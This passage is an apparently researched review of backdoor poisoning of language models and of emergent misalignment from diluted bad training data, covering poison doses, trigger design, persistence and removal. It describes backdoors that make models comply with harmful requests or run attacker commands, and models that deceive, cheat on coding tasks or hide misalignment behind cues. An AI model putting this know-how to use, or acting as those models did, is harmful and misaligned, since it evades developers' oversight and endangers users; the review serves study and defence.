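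The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned fraction was 43 times smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 600-million-parameter model trained on the least text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor was weakest in the smallest model, even though poison made up a larger fraction of that model's training data than of any other's. According to Anthropic's account of the study, gibberish appeared about 45% of the way through training in the 2-billion-parameter model, at 55% to 60% in the two larger models, and only at about 75% in the smallest, where the final increase in perplexity was about half that of the others. With 500 documents, the four models' perplexity curves rose together and ended close to one another.

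Comparing models trained with 250 and 500 poisoned documents gives further evidence that the number of documents matters. A model with 500 reaches the 150th after 30% of its training. A model with 250 reaches it after 60%, by which time it has trained on twice as much clean text. According to Anthropic's description, the backdoor still appears after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both cases, especially in the larger models. If clean text diluted the poison, the model with 250 should need more. The backdoor begins to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and somewhat later in the smaller ones.

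This also explains why 100 documents failed everywhere. Training ended just before the steep part of the dose-response curve. Souly and colleagues tried only three doses, and the threshold lies between 100 and 250, so 250 is not a measured minimum.

The count may also have stayed constant because two effects cancelled out as model size and clean text grew together. Larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples, while the additional clean text makes it harder to learn. The runs with half and twice the usual text changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. In both of the smaller models, this fourfold increase had little effect on the number of poisoned documents needed, so any weakening effect of clean text is small over that range. Over the full 43-fold range, the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of model size.

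### Poison rates from 0.1% to 5%

Pretraining 72 models takes a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues tested other variables on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through its 143,000 training steps, using partly poisoned data. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, which changes its output but leaves it coherent.

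In one set of runs, the researchers trained models for 300 steps and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Each batch had 1,024 sequences, so each run included between about 300 and 15,000 poisoned ones. Runs with a higher poisoned share acquired the backdoor earlier. But when the researchers plotted the backdoor's success against the number of poisoned sequences used so far, the runs fell on roughly the same curve, even though some had trained on far more clean text than others by the time they reached the same number.

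They then separately varied the density of each poisoned batch, as described in the first section, and how often such a batch came. Poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Spacing them further apart made little difference to the number of poisoned sequences needed. Denser batches required more poisoned sequences but slightly fewer steps on poisoned data. An extra poisoned sequence in the same batch therefore still helps, though less than one in a batch of its own, so neither the number of sequences nor the number of steps exactly measures the dose.

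In the most extreme version, Souly and colleagues used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples to train copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, all at the same learning rate. The last copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but all three had a strong backdoor after about four poisoned batches. Four batches contain 4,096 sequences, many times the 250 documents of the main experiment. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore stay the same as clean data grows but differ greatly between training set-ups.

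The poisoned model remained hard to recognise, scoring within one percentage point of the clean model on seven standard tests. Further clean training mostly removed its tendency to react to phrases that resembled the trigger. An attacker whose poison comes early in pretraining therefore ends up with a more precise backdoor, if the backdoor survives.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

The fine-tuning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. The attacker wanted it to comply with them whenever a trigger was present. Souly and colleagues built each dataset from ordinary instructions with helpful answers, poisoned samples that paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a harmful answer, and harmful requests without the trigger paired with refusals. Each dataset had as many of these refusals as poisoned samples.

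The researchers varied the total dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained five models per setting. For a given number of poisoned samples, the attack success rate was similar at every dataset size. The models still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase.

Fine-tuning did some damage, but the poison was not the main cause. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%, but a model trained on 1,000 examples without any poison scored 50%. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, the refusal rate rose from 6% to 39% in the poisoned model and to 29% in the unpoisoned one.

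The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned samples than in Llama, which they could not explain because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. For the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned samples raised the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The evidence for 100,000 examples is more limited because the cost restricted them to one run for most of the poisoned-sample counts they tested.

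### A formula for the attack success rate

"Similar at every size" leaves room for a small effect of clean data. To estimate it, Souly and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, a computer search through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits the results. For Llama, with *k* poisoned samples in a dataset of *n* examples, the search produced

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−(0.86^*k*))

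Each additional poisoned sample multiplies the exponent of *n* by 0.86. With no poisoned samples, the exponent is −1 and the success rate is close to zero. As *k* grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the success rate depends less on *n*. For example, with *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, the exponent is −0.86^10, or about −0.22. Raising 1,000 to that power gives about 0.22, and multiplying by 0.86 gives a success rate of 19%. For a dataset of 100,000 examples, the same calculation gives 7%.

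| Poisoned samples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

With 10 poisoned samples, a hundred times more data cuts the attack's success rate by almost two-thirds, but with 50 it makes practically no difference. Clean data therefore offers some protection when the number of poisoned samples is close to the threshold, and almost none when it is well above it.

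The formula can also be solved for the number of poisoned samples that gives a chosen success rate *a*:

*k* = [ln(ln *n*) − ln(ln(0.86/*a*))] / 0.151

The dataset's size appears only inside a double logarithm. For a 50% success rate, the attacker needs about 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Squaring the dataset's size, for instance from 1,000 to a million, always adds 4.6 to the number of poisoned samples needed, because it doubles ln *n*.

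Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas would fit the same points, and that a small change to the data or to the operations allowed in the search could produce a different one. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, but the model described above complied with 96% of triggered requests. A prediction for a million examples also extrapolates to ten times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment.

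The paper's formula for language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo is (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*). It reaches 80% with 32 to 37 poisoned samples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding could account for much of the gap, since changing 0.9 to 0.94 would raise the prediction to between 54 and 63. But a formula this sensitive to the second decimal place is a poor basis for forecasts. The finding that the number of poisoned samples matters far more than the size of the dataset is more reliable, because the results show it directly.

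### Learning rate, order and later training

Several other variables, including the learning rate, affect the number of poisoned samples needed more than the amount of clean data does. With the sixteenfold reduction in learning rate described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 70 more samples, and Llama showed the same tendency. By comparison, the fitted formula for Llama gives only three or four more samples for a hundredfold increase in data.

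The order of the data matters too. Attacks on Llama worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly through training. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned samples at the end, attacks with 100 or more still worked well if the learning rate was constant. If the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many real training runs, poison at the end had little effect because the updates to the model were too small by then.

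Unexpectedly, twenty poisoned samples could leave a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The ordinary instructions were the same in both cases, so training on them first must have made the backdoor harder to learn. Fewer poisoned samples were needed at the end when the dataset had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, which fits this explanation. The researchers had no good explanation for why this happens. It is an exception to their main finding, because the amount of clean data matters when all of it comes before the poison.

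Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but slowly. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. Backdoors that all started at nearly 100% success faded at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned data had been distributed across batches. One fell faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such backdoors to compare, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest. In Llama, backdoors learned at the start of fine-tuning were almost entirely lost after about 100,000 clean examples.

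Training that directly contradicts the behaviour weakens a backdoor much faster. For the language-switching backdoor, the researchers wrote corrective examples in which a question in German receives an answer in English. They trained two GPT-3.5 Turbo models on these examples, one backdoored with 90 poisoned samples and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 examples weakened the backdoors substantially, and 100 brought the success rate below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the success rate close to zero.

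None of this required knowing the trigger, but it did require knowing which behaviour to correct. A developer who does not suspect a behaviour has no reason to include examples that contradict it. Ordinary safety training already includes suitable examples for harmful requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training on harmful requests deactivated a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning, after which the model's answers were about equally harmful with and without the trigger.

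### How few examples can be enough in theory

In the two-parameter model, a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough because clean examples never affect the parameter that responds to the trigger. Two mathematical studies examine what happens when clean examples affect that parameter slightly.

The single poisoned example that Peinemann and colleagues proved sufficient for a linear classifier may have to be very strong. Their attacker chooses a direction in the space of possible inputs and places the poisoned example at a distance *r* along it. The proof requires

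*r* > ½ · (*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*))

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *R* is the maximum length of a clean input. τ is an upper limit on how closely any clean input lines up with the poisoned direction, with 0 meaning not at all. *C* sets the weight of the data relative to a penalty on large parameters.

If no clean input has any component in the poisoned direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*. This doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so one example of fixed strength is enough however much clean data there is. If clean inputs overlap with the direction even slightly, the condition requires *r* to be at least *n*τ*R*, so for a given overlap the example must become stronger in proportion to the dataset. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the attack worked on real datasets at far lower strengths. But it shows how the success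 of a constant number of poisoned examples depends on a trigger that clean data rarely resembles.

The result does not carry over directly to language models, because an attacker cannot strengthen a phrase the way they can multiply a list of numbers by a thousand. They would probably have to repeat the phrase in more documents.

Seddik and Seddik wrote their analysis partly in response to the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor is nearly constant. They treat the training data as unlimited, so their theory includes the fraction of poisoned documents but not their number. If that number stays the same while the clean text grows 22-fold, as it did between the smallest and largest models at 20 tokens per parameter, the fraction falls 22-fold. By their formulas, the trigger would have to become about 4.7 times stronger with fixed internal features, but only about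 2.2 times stronger with adaptive ones. Their theory explains why the fraction might matter less in modern networks, but it does not predict that the fraction stops mattering.

### Larger datasets and other fine-tuned models

Attackers need far fewer documents to backdoor a large model if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in these experiments, over 600 times the 250 that were enough. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because larger training sets give attackers more places to insert text while the number of documents they need hardly changes.

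Anthropic argues that this helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get any text into a training set, not by how much. It also says that an attacker with one guaranteed web page could simply make the page longer. The experiments did not compare one long document with many short ones, so they do not show whether that would work. Defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it, and they now know that a filter has to catch very small numbers of documents.

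The conclusion applies to backdoors, but not to every kind of poisoning. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), for example, general quality on clean text fell as the poisoned fraction rose.

Even for backdoors, the conclusion goes well beyond what the experiments tested. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. That is 20 tokens per parameter, and the highest ratio in the study was 40, but developers often train models on far more than 20. If clean text slightly weakens a backdoor and larger models offset this, the weakening could become visible in a small model trained on a very large dataset.

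The design of the fine-tuning datasets also limits what the experiments show. Only the number of ordinary instructions varied independently, and these have little to do with harmful requests. There were always as many refusals as poisoned samples, although refusals are the clean examples most likely to interfere with the backdoor. The experiments therefore show that unrelated clean data hardly matters, but not how the attack would work if refusals greatly outnumbered the poisoned samples or were absent. The refusals may have helped the attacker by teaching the model to comply only when the trigger is present, and Clarke and colleagues later found backdoors that, over a wide range of doses, appear only when there is clean data.

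*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* partly fills the gap. Its fine-tuning data had 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 refusal examples. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) was enough for the attack to succeed over 90% of the time with the trigger, while the model still refused almost all harmful requests without it. Refusals outnumbered poisoned examples by almost fifty to one, so the attack does not need one poisoned example for every refusal.

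Other fine-tuning studies found that a small number of poisoned examples was enough to create a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used a property of the whole prompt as the trigger instead of a particular phrase, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%.

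| Experiment | Model | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | 17 to 20 | 50% success, from the fitted formula |
| Souly and colleagues, language switching | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23 | Reliable |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 or fewer | Reliable |
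| *MetaBackdoor* | Gemma 3 4B | 90 | 91% success on average |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Llama and Qwen models | 90 | Over 90% success |
| *SilentCall* | Qwen3 4B | About 1,000 | 90% success became common |

Most of these results come from a single dataset size, so they confirm that the number of poisoned examples needed can be small, but not that it stays constant. The main exception is *SilentCall*, which varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, as described in the first section. Runs below its threshold of 750 poisoned examples failed even when poison made up nearly half of the data.

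*SilentCall* also shows that the outcome is uncertain near the threshold. Four runs on the same data with different random seeds ended with almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer could not have told from the loss which models had a working backdoor. An experimenter who ran each setting only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the clean data.

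### A harder behaviour and full post-training

The 250-document result was for a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, in models that had only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison and whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier study, tested both questions together. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

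The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. The table shows results for a trigger that does not occur in ordinary text, measured after all the clean training. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a dash marks an untested combination.

| Model | Pretraining text | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
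|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 40 billion tokens | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 100 billion tokens | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

A second trigger used text that could plausibly occur in a user's request, and 250 documents gave 0% at all three sizes. These documents were shorter than those in the gibberish experiments, at about 200 tokens each. The fairer comparison by token count is therefore with 2,500 documents, but even these had almost no effect.

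Much larger doses did work. Hu and colleagues also trained all three models on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, roughly 500,000 documents. With the second trigger, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. The dose and the amount of clean text were the same for every model, so the increase must come from model size. This supports the idea that larger models learn backdoors more easily, which could offset any weakening effect of clean text when model size and the amount of clean text grow together.

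The style of the poisoned documents mattered as much as their number. At the same 0.1%, a different style of document gave a 3% success rate in the largest model instead of 93%. A required number of documents therefore means little without a description of the behaviour and the kind of document that teaches it.

It is hard to say whether the greater difficulty comes from the behaviour or from the later training. The models rarely produced the command straight after pretraining, because they had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. The command became common only after clean fine-tuning had taught them that format. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed little. In the largest model, the success rate with the second trigger was 92% after fine-tuning, 91% after preference training and 93% at the end. The corrective training of Souly and colleagues quickly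 weakened their backdoors, but it used examples that contradicted the unwanted behaviour, which the agents' clean training did not.

The results rule out 250 documents as a general figure for pretraining backdoors, but they provide little evidence on whether the required number stays constant for this harder behaviour. At 50,000 documents, the success rate was highest in the middle-sized model, which neither the count nor the fraction of poisoned documents would predict. Differences between training runs could explain this, since three runs of the largest model with the rare trigger at 0.1% poison ended with success rates between 4% and 20%. A proper test would hold the model size fixed, use enough poison to produce a backdoor that clearly works, vary the amount of clean text, and repeat each run several times.

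## 2025 and 2026: Misaligned examples diluted with benign ones

The backdoored models in the previous section did only what their poisoned examples had taught them, such as producing gibberish or switching to German. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a model that also misbehaved in ways its training examples had not shown. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behaviour that a model learns from narrow bad examples.

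Their dataset contained only insecure code. In practice, bad training examples are usually mixed with many good ones, so other researchers diluted bad examples with benign ones to find the fraction at which misalignment appears. The fractions they found range from 1% to more than 90%.

### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rate rose to 65% when the prompts evoked programming.

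Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. Training on secure answers to the same requests produced no broad misalignment, and neither did training on the insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The misalignment therefore seemed to come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

Owain Evans, who worked on both studies, explains the idea in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A chat model plays the part of an assistant, and fine-tuning adjusts that assistant's character. Pretraining text contains many characters who are malicious in general, but hardly any who sabotage Python programs and are otherwise kind and honest. A generally malicious character is therefore easier to fit to the data. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation.

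In the two-parameter model, the rates of 20% and 65% correspond to a *b* of about −1.4 and a *w* of about 2. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, so its *b* was far lower. Training on insecure code alone mainly raised *b*, the tendency present on every prompt.

### Right and wrong answers in one dataset

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned. A version of GPT-4o that had never been safety-trained became about as misaligned, so the effect is more than the loss of refusals described earlier.

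They then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000, and tested the models on 44 questions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while with code a mild effect appeared at 75%. These fractions correspond to 1,500 and 4,500 examples. Because the total was fixed, the experiment can't show whether the fraction or the count matters.

Changes inside the model appeared at a much lower proportion of bad answers. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became noticeably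 more active when only 5% of the answers (300 examples) were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used a similar design with GPT-4o and four subject areas. They concluded that safety falls dramatically when only 10% of the data is incorrect, but their tables contradict this. After training on financial advice, the judge rated none of the models' answers as evil until more than half of the advice was wrong. At 75% wrong, the rate was 9.5% for obvious errors and 5.0% for subtle ones, and at 90% it was 22.5% and 38.9%. Models trained on faulty code gave no answers rated as evil, whatever the share of faulty code.

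The same study did find worse answers within the subject itself with 10% incorrect data. The judge rated 89 of the original GPT-4o's 100 financial answers as excellent, but only 16 after fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors (nearly all the rest were still good). However, the study's example of 100% correct data was the original model, which had no fine-tuning, so the drop could come from the style of the fine-tuning answers, including the correct ones.

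Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the lowest threshold, in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They added wrong medical answers to 10,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and tested whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for instance by telling a customer that a harmful product is healthy. When 1% of the data, or about 100 answers, was wrong, honesty scores fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B compared with the original models. The drops were larger compared with models trained on the clean instructions alone, because that training had made both models more honest.

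A second test in the same study looked for deception by comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer, and its results were much noisier. Llama's deception rate was 26% with no wrong answers in the data, 21% at 5%, 31% at 30% and 27% at 50%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty with 1% to 5% bad data, and only marginal improvements when the share was reduced from 50%.

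### Poisonous fish recipes

In all these experiments, the test questions were unlike the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues suspected that diluted bad data could have effects that such questions would not reveal. They used the term *conditional misalignment* for emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

For their first test, they generated 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked the models the eight standard questions in two versions, one ordinary and one with a reference to fish or the sea.

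After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to a question about guests for a seafood dinner.

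Misaligned answers to sea-themed questions became more common as the fraction of poisonous recipes rose. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than GPT-4o, and it gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even at 10%. Misaligned answers were therefore limited to sea-themed questions only in GPT-4o at the lower fractions.

Fish acts as the trigger here, although nobody chose it as a secret phrase. Every fish recipe was poisonous and no other recipe was, so the clean examples all had *t* = 0 and could barely change *w*. Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether adding clean examples with the same feature, in this case safe fish recipes, would remove the effect.

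### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

Their second test used the original insecure code, diluted with helpful and harmless answers to ordinary chat requests. They trained three models for most mixtures and asked each of the eight questions 100 times. They asked the questions both alone and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The system prompt is harmless but resembles the coding examples.

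| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, questions alone | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, questions alone | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When clean conversation made up a tenth of the training data, the standard questions detected almost none of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found a rate of about 20% on these questions with undiluted insecure code. But with the Python format, GPT-4o's rate hardly changed when the insecure code was cut from 90% to 20% of the mixture, and some misalignment remained when it was only 5%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this format.

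In the two-parameter model, the 20% mixture gives GPT-4o a *b* below −5.5 and a *w* above 4.2. The undiluted model had a *b* of about −1.4 and a *w* of about 2, though the comparison is rough because the 65% used to estimate that *w* came from a different way of evoking code. Clean conversations pushed *b* down almost to where it started, and training on the insecure code could then lower the loss only by raising *w*. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that training on bad data shifts both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that dilution mainly reverses the general shift.

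Inexact cues also worked. Questions embedded in other kinds of code template raised the rate, and a note that the user was a Python programmer raised it somewhat less. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese open model. When the researchers trained that model on bad security advice instead of code, asking it to explain things to a beginner was enough to bring out the misalignment.

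The average over eight questions hid some odd results. GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when asked what it would wish for after training on some intermediate mixtures than after training on mixtures with more insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at 20%, 50% and 90% insecure code to check this, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest rates did not overlap. Neither simple dilution nor the two-parameter model can produce a rate of misaligned answers that falls as the share of insecure code rises.

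An earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues used far fewer examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 clean examples and 90 questions (2.9% of the data) whose answers matched facts about Hitler, such as his favourite composer. None of these answers was harmful in itself, and all the questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When prompts asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. It behaved normally otherwise. Similar numbers of examples were enough to create backdoors through fine-tuning.

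### Conditional misalignment without clean data

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tests whether a model needs clean data to learn to confine its bad behaviour to one context. Saxena fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 1,247 pieces of harmful medical advice and no clean data. Every example included an instruction about the format of the answer. The models gave misaligned answers to 12% to 23% of the standard questions with that instruction, and to between 0% and 1% without it.

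Adding 423 clean medical examples without the instruction made almost no difference to either rate. This is one of the few comparisons that varied the clean data while keeping the number of bad examples fixed, and it suggests that the number of bad examples matters more than their fraction. But the evidence is weak, because the fraction only fell from 100% to 75%.

The two-parameter model accounts for most of this result. If every training example has *t* = 1, each step raises *b* and *w* by the same amount. Suppose *b* starts at −7, a rate of 0.1%, and training raises the rate with the cue to 20%. The log-odds with the cue have risen by 5.6. Half of that rise is in *b*, so the rate without the cue is still only 1.5%. The behaviour therefore looks almost completely confined to cases with the cue, even though both parameters rose equally.

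Misalignment was less confined to prompts with the cue for financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the cue and 21% to 40% with it. Saxena suggests that bad financial advice is harder to keep separate because ideas such as risk and return are so common in general knowledge. So a cue alone can produce conditional misalignment, and clean data then removes much of the misalignment that would otherwise appear without the cue.

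### Why the thresholds disagree

| Study | Bad examples | Clean examples | Test | Lowest fraction with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 44 ordinary questions | 25% |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | 44 ordinary questions | 75% |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Either of these | Matching correct answers | "Toxic persona" feature | 5% |
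| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial advice | Correct financial advice | Ordinary questions | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Faulty code | Correct code | Ordinary questions | None up to 90% |
| Hu, Wang and colleagues | Wrong medical answers | General instructions | Honesty under pressure | 1% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Chat | Ordinary questions | Below 0.4% misaligned up to 90% |
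| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Chat | Answers as a Python string | 5% |

(The two rows for Dubiński and colleagues are for GPT-4o.)

The largest differences come from the choice of test. Ordinary questions measure *b* and not *w*, so a threshold found with them is only the dose at which *b* becomes noticeable. For the same GPT-4o models, trained on the same mixtures of code and chat, the threshold is either 5% or above 90%, depending on the format of the answer. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) warns more generally that studies of how models generalise can mislead when the test prompts differ from the training prompts and the researchers do not control for the difference.

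By contrast, the honesty test of Hu, Wang and colleagues measures whether the model makes false statements, and the wrong medical answers in the training data are themselves false statements. The training data therefore resembles the tested behaviour more than insecure code resembles praise for Nazis, which may be why 100 examples were enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate cannot distinguish such cases, and measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately.

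The two studies also used different clean data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure answers to the same requests. The requests gave no cue to which kind of answer would follow, so the clean examples also had *t* = 1 and worked directly against the bad ones. The two-parameter model predicts that the fraction matters in that case. Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with chat, which barely changed *w*. Nobody has tested the OpenAI mixtures with a coding cue, so it is unclear whether the early rise in the "toxic persona" feature was a sign of conditional misalignment.

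Ouyang and colleagues may have found no effect from code because they set the *temperature* to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token at every step. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question at a temperature of 1, where less likely answers also appear. A model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 can show no misalignment at zero.

Results also vary with the model and the length of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Most of the affected models had learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem. Evans says that training on insecure code affects weaker models less reliably, perhaps because they don't understand why hiding a security flaw is malicious,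 but that other bad datasets do affect them. Saxena's results with small models fit this.

Even within one dataset, bad examples differ in how they affect misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples lowered a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Two mixtures with the same fraction of bad examples can therefore misalign a model to very different degrees.

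Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, mixed between 1% and 50% general instructions into misaligned data. They also developed a way to select clean examples to which a misaligned model would assign low probability, since those counteract misalignment most. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this was the best defence in that study, but it could still leave conditional misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in a model's statements about itself worked better than ordinary clean instructions for one GPT-4.1 dataset.

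### Clean training afterwards

Developers can also train on clean data after the bad data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code, in batches of four. After 35 steps, or about 140 examples, the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The researchers report that 200 examples are enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

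The repair was not quite complete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Training on clean data from another subject, health advice, mostly removed the misbehaviour that had spread beyond coding, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the repair with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 clean conversations and tested the models with the Python format. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the questions alone, but 0.41% of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. All the remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions. The pattern was similar in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 clean conversations.

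A rate of 0.41% is low, and far below the 22.3% that the 20% mixture produced in the same format. The order of training probably explains much of the difference, as with the backdoors that faded when Souly and colleagues put the poison first. Clean training afterwards therefore looks like a considerably better remedy than dilution, although it is not a complete one. (Dubiński and colleagues tested a third remedy, a training prompt that excuses the bad behaviour, and found that this prompt can itself become a trigger.)

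Larger effects can remain when the clean training covers only some of a model's uses. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during realistic reinforcement learning, and it became broadly misaligned. They then gave it ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model was tested as an agent.

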